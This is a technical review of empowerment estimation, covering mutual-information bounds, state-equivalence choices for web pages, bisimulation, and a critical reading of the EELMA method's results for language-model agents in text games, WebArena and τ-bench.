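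The log₂ K limit applies to the average InfoNCE value, not to individual scores, so the difference could in principle be accurate even where the plain estimate has reached its limit of 8 bits. But if the state alone is nearly always enough to pick the right candidate, the network gets little training signal about what the action adds. A batch with many examples from the same page would provide more of that signal.

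Myers and colleagues tested the method by how well the robot helped a simulated person in a gridworld, where it could move obstacles out of the person's way. With two obstacles, an earlier method that measures how widely the outcomes of random actions vary did as well as the new one and learned faster. With more obstacles, the earlier method did worse than a robot acting at random, while the new method earned much higher rewards. The table gives the rewards in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a model trained to imitate human players took the person's role.

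| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferring the person's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These rewards are evidence that the learned quantity guides the robot toward useful actions. They are little evidence that its value in bits is accurate, because a robot can help by getting out of the way even if the estimate is too high or too low. In 2026 Song and colleagues extended the estimation of effective empowerment to text with a method called EELMA.

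### How much a sample can guarantee

Large values of mutual information are difficult to establish with any estimator. McAllester and Stratos consider methods whose lower bound on mutual information is guaranteed to be correct with 99% probability for every distribution. They prove that with N ≥ 50 independent samples, such a method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time.

The reason is that a sample without repeats gives no sign of how many outcomes it came from. Suppose 100 trials produce 100 different outcomes. With a million equally likely outcomes, this would happen 99.5% of the time, and with a trillion, almost always. A method that must be right in both cases can't give a lower bound above the 20 bits that a million outcomes allow. For 100 samples, the theorem gives almost the same figure, 20.5 bits.

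The limit is stricter for estimates that rely on shuffled pairs. Even given the exact joint distribution of actions and outcomes, a method with only N shuffled pairs could guarantee no more than ln N nats, so each further bit requires twice as many samples. This is because an event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one in four chance of being absent from N samples, and such an event could dominate the average of e^f. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof by Belghazi and colleagues, which had seemed to show that MINE's estimates improve much faster with more samples. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later derived new error bounds, which also include the error from a network too small to represent the best scores.

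These theorems limit what a method can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. Each estimator received 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps, and they tuned its settings to bring the final estimate as close to the true value as possible. The table gives the results converted to bits.

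| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 72.8 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed log₂ 128, or 7 bits. MINE and NWJ can exceed that but were unstable, and they would probably do worse without the true value to tune against. The difference-of-entropies method was accurate throughout. The version shown had the advantage of modelling the data with the correct type of distribution, but the method did about as well with a slightly wrong one.

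The decoder bound is not subject to the limit when the experimenter chooses the actions. Suppose a program draws five-click sequences uniformly, so their entropy is known to be 28.2 bits. Only the decoder's log loss then has to be estimated, which is an ordinary average. If 1% of the decoder's probability is assigned to a uniform guess, its loss never exceeds about 35 bits. With 10,000 new trials, the measured average is then within 0.5 bits of its true value with 95% confidence. A measured average of 3 bits would therefore establish at least 24.7 bits of control. At two seconds a click, these trials would take about 28 hours, not counting the trials needed for training.

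This works because the action distribution is known, so the method no longer has to be right for every possible distribution. The advantage disappears when an observed agent's choices depend on goals that the evaluator can't see. The entropy of the agent's actions is then also unknown, and the same limit applies to guaranteeing that this entropy is large.

### Learning skills without a simulator

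Estimating the maximum requires more data than estimating the information in one fixed way of acting, because the program must compare many candidates. The Skillset Empowerment algorithm fits the decoder to each candidate set of skills, which avoids the problem of a decoder that doesn't recognise new outcomes. It may compare thousands of slightly different policies before each update, and each policy needs its own trial runs, so the method is only practical with a simulator.

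Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, replace most of these runs with predictions. One network predicts a short code for the final state from the starting state and the action sequence. Another produces a code from the final state that actually occurred. The score for a set of skills is

(information between skills and predicted codes) − (average KL divergence between predicted and actual codes)

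The first term rises when skills use different actions, even if the results are the same, and the second lowers the score when different actions have the same result. Suppose two skills follow different paths to the same place. If the first network assigns them different codes, the first term is 1 bit. The second network receives only the final state, so the best it can do is give each code a probability of 0.5. The second term then subtracts 1 bit, and the score is zero. If the paths led to different places, the second network's codes could match the first's exactly, and the score would be 1 bit.

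Estimating the first term requires only predicted codes, and the second can mostly reuse stored experience. Levy and colleagues prove that their score and the mutual information between skills and final states have the same best policy under certain conditions, which they consider more realistic for small sets of skills. The score itself isn't guaranteed to lie on either side of that mutual information. They therefore report results with the ordinary decoder bound, measured from one starting state and converted to bits here:

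| Environment | Latent-predictive | Skillset Empowerment with a simulator | Skillset Empowerment with another learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, moving | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Four rooms, moving an object | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Changing image, moving | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Changing image, moving an object | 9.4 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Car on a hill | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

In the four-room tasks, each step also moves the agent to the matching position in a randomly chosen room. In the image tasks, every pixel of the background changes at each step. The method in the last column isn't trained to keep different final states apart in its codes, so it can merge outcomes the agent controls.

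The first row also shows that a lower bound can be well below the maximum. Empowerment is at least as high as the better of the two results, so Skillset Empowerment missed at least 2 bits there, or three quarters of the distinguishable skills, even with a perfect simulator. Neither result shows how much more a better search would find.

The method avoids the simulator but still needs a lot of computation, because it trains a separate network to evaluate changes to each parameter of the policy, so Levy and colleagues kept the underlying environments simple. The method's skills also fix all actions in advance, which makes it hard to reach a particular state over a long horizon when random events occur. A website that sometimes shows a login form would cause this problem within a few clicks.

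## Deciding which observations count as the same state

To estimate an agent's control from experience, we need to know when it has reached the same state twice. In a gridworld, a program can compare coordinates. But a web page may show new advertisements and a new time at every visit, and a language model can describe one situation in thousands of ways, so someone has to decide which differences matter. With text, that decision alone can change an estimate from zero to its maximum.

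### When every string is its own state

The plug-in estimator puts observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. For an action A, a current observation O and a future observation O′, it calculates

I(A; O′ | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O′, O)

If every current observation is a unique string, each string occurs with only one action. The frequencies then give that action a probability of 1, so H(A | O) is zero. The other term can't be larger, so it is also zero, and the estimate is zero bits however much the agent controls.

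Suppose the current page always has the same text, but every future observation is unique. Each future string follows exactly one action in the data and identifies it, so H(A | O′, O) is zero. The estimate is therefore H(A | O), the full entropy of the actions. If an agent clicks 50 buttons that do nothing, each equally often, it appears to have 5.6 bits of control.

If strings sometimes repeat, the errors are smaller but still serious. The table gives the average estimate in a large data set for a page with two buttons that the agent clicks at random.

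| Times each string occurs | Working buttons, wording of current page varies (true value 1 bit) | Dead buttons, wording of result varies (true value 0 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

When each string occurs twice, a page where the agent has complete control gets the same score as a page where it has none. Collecting more data helps only if the strings start to repeat, which they never will if each contains a timestamp. If the wording of both the current page and the result is unique, the estimate is zero, because the current page already identifies the action taken.

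Treating too many observations as the same also causes errors. Merging outcomes cannot raise the true information between actions and outcomes, but merging current states can. Suppose an agent always clicks "next" on one page and "back" on another, and each page leads to its own follow-up whatever the agent clicks. Each page gives zero bits on its own. If a program treats the two pages as one state and the agent visits them equally often, the estimate is 1 bit, because the click identifies the page and therefore predicts the follow-up.

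### Testing learned embeddings on reworded text

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Ideally, texts with the same meaning get similar lists. EELMA, a method for text agents by Song and colleagues, compares embeddings instead of strings. To test whether this handles differences in wording, Song and colleagues used text versions of two games whose true states they knew: a gridworld with movable boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three rods. A small language model reworded every observation, with instructions to vary its vocabulary as much as possible. For example, it described a rod holding disk 3 as a peg with "the third ring" or a tower with "a single large disc (3)".

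The reference values come from counts of the original observations. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the reference across states, and all figures are in bits.

| Method | Gridworld error | Gridworld mean | Hanoi error | Hanoi mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text (reference) | – | 0.134 | – | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original text | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Counting, reworded text | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
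| EELMA, reworded text | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, rewording the observations cuts the counting-based estimate of information by over 90%, as expected when most current observations are unique. It hardly changes EELMA's estimates.

The Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile. EELMA's error is lower with rewording than without it, yet its mean falls to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the reference mean and below the mean from counting. If the error and the means cover the same states with the same weights, the root-mean-square error must be at least 0.270 bits, the difference between EELMA's mean and the reference mean. The reported error is 0.127. The main text reports the errors and describes EELMA as robust in both games, while an appendix reports the means and describes substantial degradation in the Tower of Hanoi. Different runs or weights could explain the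 gap. Without such an explanation, the low error isn't good evidence that EELMA handles rewording in this game.

Gridworld was also the easier test. The language model had instructions to keep all coordinates exactly as given, so the numbers that define the state stayed the same in every rewording, and a short program could probably have extracted them. The Tower of Hanoi rewordings were less faithful. One replaced the disk numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 with "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

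Song and colleagues then used the reworded Gridworld to compare encoders, the pretrained networks that produce the embeddings. They also varied how much of the encoder they trained. LoRA, a common compromise, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

| Encoder | Parameters | Training | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 22 million | LoRA | 0.034 |
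| E5-Base-v2 | 110 million | LoRA | 0.045 |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | LoRA | 0.054 |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | none | 0.107 |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | last two layers | collapsed |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | all layers | collapsed |

LoRA halved the error of the untrained encoder. Song and colleagues attribute the collapses to large updates combined with a training objective that is sensitive to the makeup of each batch, and suggest that other learning rates might prevent them. The smallest encoder did best, so a larger encoder isn't necessarily more accurate. Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because E5-Small-v2 with LoRA had errors of 0.048, 0.054 and 0.056 bits in three tests. For web pages, which are much longer, Song and colleagues used a far larger encoder, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, so the Gridworld comparison doesn't show how well that encoder recognises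 equivalent pages.

### Histories as states

Turner and a critic had a similar dispute online over POWER. The critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree. If every state offers the same number of actions, the tree looks the same from every state. If each state also has an independent reward from the same distribution, every state has equal POWER.

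In the one-choice setting of the running example, four dead buttons on a page all lead to the same outcome, so POWER is 0.5 and empowerment is zero. If the state includes a log of clicks, each click leads to a different outcome. POWER then rises to 0.8 and empowerment to 2 bits, the same as for four working links, and the reachable-state count rises from 1 to 4. Unique future strings cause the same overestimate in the plug-in estimator, but here more data would not correct it, because these values are exact for this definition of the state.

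The critic argued that this can happen outside contrived cases. If a state specifies the position of every atom, almost any two courses of action lead to different states. The same could be true of a sales chatbot whose state is the whole conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window.

Turner acknowledged some dependence on modelling choices but replied that one should check conclusions under plausible choices. He thought odd results from an odd model did little to discredit the definition. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he went further and argued that the agent's design and the dynamics of the task determine the model. For example, a Pac-Man agent receives game screens and sends moves, so one can check how its software encodes the "game over" screen and rule out a model that splits that screen into 5 googolplex different states. Such a model would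 make dying attractive for most reward functions.

Turner accepted that POWER is constant in the chatbot example and saw no problem with this. If nothing can ever limit what the chatbot writes, no state gives it more options than another. He also pointed out that ordinary records differ from the imagined log. A security camera can't film later actions by a robot that no longer exists, so the robot still loses its options when it is destroyed.

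This answers the objection for Pac-Man but not for language model agents, whose input often includes their own history. In the web experiments by Song and colleagues, the agent's prompt states its previous action. If the whole prompt counts as the state, the next state always reveals the last click, and even a button that does nothing appears to give the agent control. The evaluator therefore has to ignore part of the agent's input, which is a modelling choice. Another participant in the exchange similarly argued that any subjectivity moves into the choice of interface. One could also model Pac-Man with only three states, and then avoiding the ghost would no longer look like seeking power.

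Turner later considered rewards that depend on features of a state:

R(s) = α · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, such as the resources a player holds, and α is a list of weights. States with the same features have the same reward, so if the log isn't a feature, it can't add to POWER. In one of Turner's small gridworlds, going left leads to two possible final states and going right leads to three. When each state can have its own reward, his earlier theorems guarantee that going right is optimal for at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function. If the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a cell, with one shape available on the left and two on the right, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

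By this point the two positions were close. The critic had said that POWER might match the intuitive idea of power under a suitable reward distribution, and proposed giving simpler reward functions more weight. Turner agreed that POWER with independent rewards is uninformative when the state includes a complete log, and noted that the goals people might give an agent have more structure. He was less sure that simplicity alone would provide that structure, since some simple goals also depend on past actions.

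An evaluator who uses features still has some choices to make. In Turner's example, the reward in a strategy game is a weighted sum of the player's resources at the end. If every weight is negative, the best policy is to throw the resources away. When such weights are common in the distribution, the ability to gather resources counts for little.

### What counts as the same web page

Suppose a shopping page has four buttons. One adds an item to the basket, one opens the checkout, one reloads the page with new advertisements, and one closes a banner.

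- If the page address defines the state, only the checkout button makes a difference, so there are two outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit.
- If the database of baskets and orders defines the state, empowerment is again 1 bit, but now only the basket button makes a difference.
- If the full text of the page defines the state, all four outcomes differ and empowerment is 2 bits.
- The address and the database together distinguish three outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits. This is probably closest to what a shopper would say.

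The table compares the main options for web and tool environments. The accessibility tree is a simplified listing of a page's text and controls. A trajectory graph combines recorded runs into one diagram.

| Definition of state | Treats as the same | Treats as different |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | Pages with different forms, menus or baskets at one address | Copies of a page whose addresses contain different tracking codes |
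| Full page text | Exact copies only | Pages with different advertisements or timestamps |
| Accessibility tree | Pages that differ only in styling | Pages with different product names, prices or messages |
| Database contents | Different wordings of a reply, failed requests, and anything the agent merely read | Any change to a record, including a new log entry |
| Learned embedding | Pages that training has placed close together | Pages whose differences help to predict the future |
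| Trajectory graph | Actions that have the same standard form | Different actions, even if they have the same effect |

Comparing database contents works well for identifying states in tool-use tasks, because an invalid request may produce any of a hundred error messages without changing a record. But this method misses changes in what the agent knows. An agent that has just found a password can now log in, even though no record has changed.

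The accessibility tree can also merge pages by accident. Song and colleagues limit each observation to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), so two pages that differ only after that point look identical.

*WebGraphEval* builds a trajectory graph from thousands of runs by six web agents, encoding their actions in a standard form and merging recurring behaviour. This makes it possible to compare agents and find redundant steps. But measuring control with a graph of actions is risky, because if the action that led to a point in the graph also identifies that point, actions predict outcomes perfectly by construction.

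Software testers have studied page equivalence for years, because crawlers that automatically explore web applications waste time if they keep testing the same page. *A Brief History of Web Crawlers* (2014) explains that comparing addresses was enough for traditional sites but not for pages that scripts can change. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Web Application Security Testing* (2020) says that comparing fingerprints of the pages' underlying code is too strict, and describes a compromise that merges pages if their cleaned-up addresses match and their links, forms and script events overlap enough.

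The choice of which observations count as the same state can more than double an empowerment estimate. *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues, 2023) used 1,313 saved pages from nine web applications, which human labellers had grouped into 216 logical pages. In the most extreme application, 150 saved pages represented only 10 logical ones. An agent that could choose freely among those pages would have 7.2 bits of empowerment if each saved page were a state, but 3.3 bits if each logical page were.

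Kanaththage and colleagues trained a neural network to detect whether two pages were duplicates or near-duplicates. It achieved an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1). A hybrid of structure and appearance scored 0.76, page structure alone 0.67, and screenshots 0.65. However, they trained a separate classifier for each application and split the data by pairs, so most pages in the test pairs would also have appeared in training pairs. The 0.96 is therefore little evidence of how well the network would perform on a website it wasn't trained on.

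A good score on pairs of pages also doesn't guarantee a good set of states. In one application, a simulated crawler with the best network kept only half of the logical pages. A crawler discards a new page if it matches any page already in its model, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of known pages. If each comparison had an independent 3% chance of a false match, a crawler with 24 known pages would wrongly discard a new page 52% of the time.

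Testers also need a different kind of equivalence from someone measuring power. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) defines two pages as near-duplicates if their differences don't change the overall functionality of either. In an example from Kanaththage and colleagues, the details pages of two hotels are near-duplicates, since testing one is as good as testing the other. But a traveller wants to choose between the hotels, and if a site offers 50, this rule reduces the information in that choice from 5.6 bits to zero.

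Even among testing programs, the best definition depends on how the program uses it. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two exploration programs with six definitions of state and measured how much of each application's code they ran. On one application, the crawler Crawljax ran 34% of the code with WebEmbed, the method from Kanaththage and colleagues, and 72% with another learned classifier. WebExplor, which uses reinforcement learning, ran between 60% and 70% with all six definitions. Overall, Crawljax did better with stricter definitions and WebExplor with more compact ones.

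Liu and colleagues also found that one tool can visit more of an application's states than another while running less of its code. On a publishing application, WebExplor reached 66% of the known states but ran 24% of the code, while Crawljax reached 31% of the states and ran 33% of the code. A reachable-state count gives every state equal weight, so it would rank WebExplor higher here.

### Bisimulation and controllable features

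*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) described extracting the right states from raw observations as an art performed by human designers, and proposed a formal criterion for automating it. Bisimulation uses a different criterion, merging states only if the differences between them never matter later.

The evaluator gives every state a label that records what matters, such as the agent's orders and whether it is logged in. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and every action gives them the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. To find these groups, the evaluator starts by grouping states that share a label. It then splits any group whose members differ, for some action, in their probability of moving into some group, including their own, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

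Two product pages with the same labels but different advertisements stay in one group if all their buttons have the same effects. If the "buy" button works on only one of them, the procedure separates them, because only that page can lead to a completed order. Similarly, two states that differ only in the student's blog are bisimilar as long as nobody reads it, but not if a reader might expel the student because of an entry and the labels record enrolment.

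Bisimilar states have the same optimal value for every reward function that depends only on the labels. They therefore have the same POWER when averaged over such rewards, and the same empowerment over future groups. But the result depends on the labels. Without labels, all states start in one group and every action leads back to it with certainty, so the group never splits and empowerment is zero everywhere.

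Exact bisimulation is also brittle. If a button works 70% of the time on one page and 69% on another, the pages are not bisimilar. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance, which for a reward function R is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s) − R(t)| + γ · W_a(s, t) ]

W_a(s, t) is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the distribution of outcomes of action a in state s into its distribution in state t. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance d between them. Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 on every later step if it works and 0 if it fails. At γ = 0.9, a page whose button always works is 9 away from one whose button never works. The two pages here are only 0.09 apart, so merging them would do little harm.

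Both versions require transition probabilities and require actions to correspond between states. Two pages that differ only in the order of their buttons are not bisimilar if actions identify buttons by position ("click the third button"), but they can be if actions identify buttons by label ("click buy").

Controllable-feature representations don't require labels. A network φ compresses each observation, and a second network predicts the agent's action from φ(current observation) and φ(next observation). If the compression is tight enough, φ drops advertisements and clocks because they don't help identify the action. The decoder bound uses the same prediction task, but here the task determines what the state contains.

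If φ is trained to identify actions from observations only one step apart, it can discard too much. For example, the menu that opened may be enough to identify a click, so φ may drop whether the agent is logged in, even though this determines what the agent can do three clicks later. Training φ on observations several steps apart reduces this problem. Another problem arises when a page displays the agent's last action, because φ can keep that line and ignore everything else.

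A related approach starts from what the agent can perceive. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, one can simplify a model of the world without changing the agent's internal process. The simplified model can serve as a minimal world model. Like empowerment over sensor readings, it can leave out effects the agent can't perceive.

Bisimulation and controllable features also differ in how they treat control that serves no purpose. In the earlier example of a person with seven switches that affect none of their goals, controllable features would preserve the position of every switch, while bisimulation with the goals as labels would merge all 128 combinations.

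## Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

EELMA estimates effective empowerment from a record of what a language model agent read and did. Jinyeop Song's project page, *EELMA* (2025), presents the method as a way to notice when an agent is gaining unintended power. The version published at ICML 2026 puts more weight on comparing agents' abilities without writing a test for each ability.

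### From recorded runs to a number

The method has five steps.

1. Agents pursue many different goals, and a program records every observation and action.
2. For each observation o and action a, the program draws a later observation o′ from the same run. It lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.
3. A pretrained text encoder and a small additional network turn each text into a list of 32 numbers. Adding the lists for o and a gives a single list that represents both.
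4. Two scores learn to pick the true o′ out of a batch of 256 candidates, most of them from other runs. The score f(o, a, o′) uses the action, and the score g(o, o′) leaves it out.
5. The program subtracts one score from the other and averages over the data:

estimated empowerment = average of [f(o, a, o′) − g(o, o′)]

With ideal training, f is the logarithm of p(o′ | o, a)/p(o′) and g is the logarithm of p(o′ | o)/p(o′). Subtracting g from f cancels p(o′), as in Myers and colleagues' method for assisting people. The difference measures how much more likely the later observation is after this action than after the agent's usual mix of actions on the same page. In state A of the running example, an agent that chooses evenly makes each outcome twice as likely by taking the matching action, so every pair contributes 1 bit.

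Training takes about four hours on one data-centre processor. For the web experiments, this added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs, and the estimates hardly changed once the program had half the data.

### Why the estimate can be too high or negative

The subtraction relies on an exact identity:

I(A; O′ | O) = I(O, A; O′) − I(O; O′)

InfoNCE gives a lower bound on each term on the right, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference. Underestimating the second term raises the result. Suppose the true values are 7.0 and 6.5 bits, so the action contributes 0.5 bits. If training recovers 6.8 and 6.0 bits, the difference is 0.8, which is too high. If it recovers 6.3 and 6.4, the difference is −0.1, although mutual information is never negative.

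EELMA's estimate is even looser because it is the difference between the average scores, not between the two bounds. Training only requires the network to score the true future above the other candidates. If the network added 3 to every candidate's score for some page and action, its guesses would stay the same and training wouldn't correct the shift, but the estimate for that pair would rise by 3 nats, or 4.3 bits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that each score has an unknown shift like this, and expect both shifts to vanish as the batch grows. Their loss function doesn't ensure this, because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves the guesses unchanged at any batch size. Subtracting from each score the logarithm of the average exponentiated score in its batch would remove the shift and restore InfoNCE's ceiling of 8 bits on each term.

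In practice the shifts seem fairly stable. Three training runs on the same web data gave estimates with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.06 bits, and in the small games the estimates are close to direct counts (a later section examines that agreement). All three runs could still share the same error. An evaluator who measures 0.5 bits can't conclude that the agent has at least 0.5 bits of control, even though an appendix to the paper calls the estimate a variational lower bound.

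### Chain of thought, memory and model size in text games

In the text version of Gridworld, the agent tries to reach a random free cell. In the Tower of Hanoi, it tries to turn one random arrangement of disks into another. Average reward over such goals is close to an average over the game's states, so both games offer favourable conditions for testing the hypothesis that effective empowerment tracks average performance.

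The first experiments matched expectations. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had very little effective empowerment when immovable boxes confined it to two cells, more when there was a way out, and most when it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more effective empowerment when the disks were spread over the rods than when they formed one stack. In both games, valid moves scored higher than invalid ones, which change nothing.

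Song and colleagues then made the games harder by raising the number of boxes on a 4 × 4 grid from four to seven, and the number of disks from three to five. More boxes leave less room to move, which alone could lower effective empowerment, so they compared it with the maximum computed by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Effective empowerment fell relative to that maximum, so the agents were using a smaller share of the control available to them, and their reward also fell.

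Further experiments varied the agents, using 1,600 runs of Gridworld with six boxes and 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Chain of thought, the instruction to reason step by step before acting, had the largest effect. Without it, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The paper gives these falls as 99% and 65%, which doesn't quite match the rounded figures. Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

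Model size had a less consistent effect. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, larger models had higher effective empowerment. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 showed no clear trend. Closed models generally scored higher than open ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini.

Mean reward rose and fell with effective empowerment across all these variations. This is probably partly because an agent that keeps attempting invalid moves stays where it is, which lowers both numbers. The games are good evidence that the measure detects agents that can't get anything to happen, and weaker evidence that it can rank competent ones.

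### Speed and success in WebArena

In the WebArena benchmark, agents use working copies of websites to carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a brand of printer. Song and colleagues used four of its sites, which were the code-hosting service GitLab, a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They added goals written by a language model to get enough runs to train EELMA, but computed reward only from the original tasks. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models.

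| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
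| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |
| Shopping admin | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shopping admin | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shopping admin | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o had the highest effective empowerment on all four sites. It also earned the highest discounted reward on three of them, but GitLab was the only site where it completed the most tasks.

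The difference comes from the discount, which reduces the reward for a success with each additional step. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106. But o3's successful runs took 19.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for GPT-4o, so its average reward per success was 0.19, compared with 0.38. o3 therefore scored lower on reward despite completing more tasks. It also scored lower on effective empowerment.

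Across the twelve rows of the table, effective empowerment has a rank correlation of 0.43 with discounted reward and 0.10 with the plain completion rate. The measure seems to track how quickly an agent completes tasks more than whether it completes them. This makes some sense because effective empowerment also gives more weight to the near future, and each action of a slow agent does little to change the near future. But twelve points are too few to settle the question, and the completion rates are uncertain enough that a gap of three tasks on Reddit could easily be chance.

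Song and colleagues report much stronger correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 within GitLab, Reddit and Shopping admin, where they also include Qwen2.5-32B. They use the symbol for a rank correlation, but with four models and no ties a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so they must have calculated these figures in another way or over more points. In Shopping the relationship was flat. They suggest that reasoning about prices limited the agents' performance there, so more control over the site didn't help. Browsing outside the test site inflated Qwen's score on Reddit, an error discussed in the next section.

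### Tool use, and comparison with measures of variety

An earlier version of the paper by Song and colleagues covered only games and web browsing. The ICML version adds τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents answer customer requests by calling software functions. On 50 airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.59 bits at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. The three models ranked in the same order by discounted reward.

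The airline result is consistent with the hypothesis but adds little support for it. Two orderings of three models agree by chance one time in six, and the pass rates ranged only from 28% to 34%, a difference of three tasks if each model attempted every task once. On the retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, the order was reversed.

Some statistics simpler than EELMA also need no goals. *Visitation entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over different states, and *action entropy* does the same for its actions. *State coverage* measures how many of the states it visits. Effective empowerment also rises with variety, but unlike these statistics, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it subtracts the variety that the action doesn't account for. In state B of the running example, the result is zero. An agent that clicks through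 16 pages in a fixed loop has 4 bits of visitation entropy but no effective empowerment, because the current page already determines the next one.

The table gives each statistic's rank correlation with discounted reward. The WebArena column covers 16 combinations of model and site, and the τ-bench column covers six combinations of model and task type.

| Statistic | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
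| EELMA's estimate | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Share of states that are unique | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Length of run | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

EELMA has the highest correlation in both columns, while visitation entropy ranks the τ-bench results in nearly reverse order because weaker models made more varied tool calls. But neither of EELMA's correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the points were independent, unrelated rankings would give a coefficient at least this far from zero about 13% of the time in either column. In τ-bench, the coefficient for the share of unique states is close to EELMA's, and swapping two neighbouring points in one of the rankings can change a coefficient by as much as the difference between the two measures.

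The 0.71 correlation is also weaker evidence that EELMA can rank models than it appears. EELMA orders the models correctly on airline tasks but in reverse on retail tasks, so the positive correlation must come mainly from airline tasks having higher reward and higher effective empowerment than retail tasks. That could help someone compare environments, but not choose between two agents.

### Detecting a login

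Song and colleagues also tested whether single actions that give an agent more access stand out. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find the page that held the username and password and type both into a form before it could start its task.

GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when its prompt included the previous step. With the same memory, GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs. Without memory, GPT-4o failed in all 20 runs. The standard prompt for these agents gives the address of the page with the credentials, but the paper doesn't state whether the login runs used that prompt. If they did, the agents only had to follow the address to find the credentials. In either case, the assigned task required the login, so the runs aren't examples of an agent seeking power on its own initiative.

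The table gives the average EELMA score for entries in the login form.

| Entry | Valid | Number | Invalid | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits | 458 | 0.170 bits | 22 |
| Password | 0.210 bits | 244 | −0.152 bits | 265 |
| Both | 0.365 bits | 702 | −0.127 bits | 287 |

Some runs contain many entries, so the paper also averages within each run. The valid entries then score 0.268 bits and the invalid ones −0.094. This difference is still statistically significant (p < 0.001), but not for usernames alone.

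The negative averages must be errors, because the true score of an action is a KL divergence between the distribution of futures that follow it and the usual distribution of futures, which can't be negative. The high score for valid usernames is also odd, because a username doesn't give access by itself. An agent that types the right username has probably already found the password. Entering the username then predicts the login without causing it, and mutual information doesn't distinguish prediction from causation.

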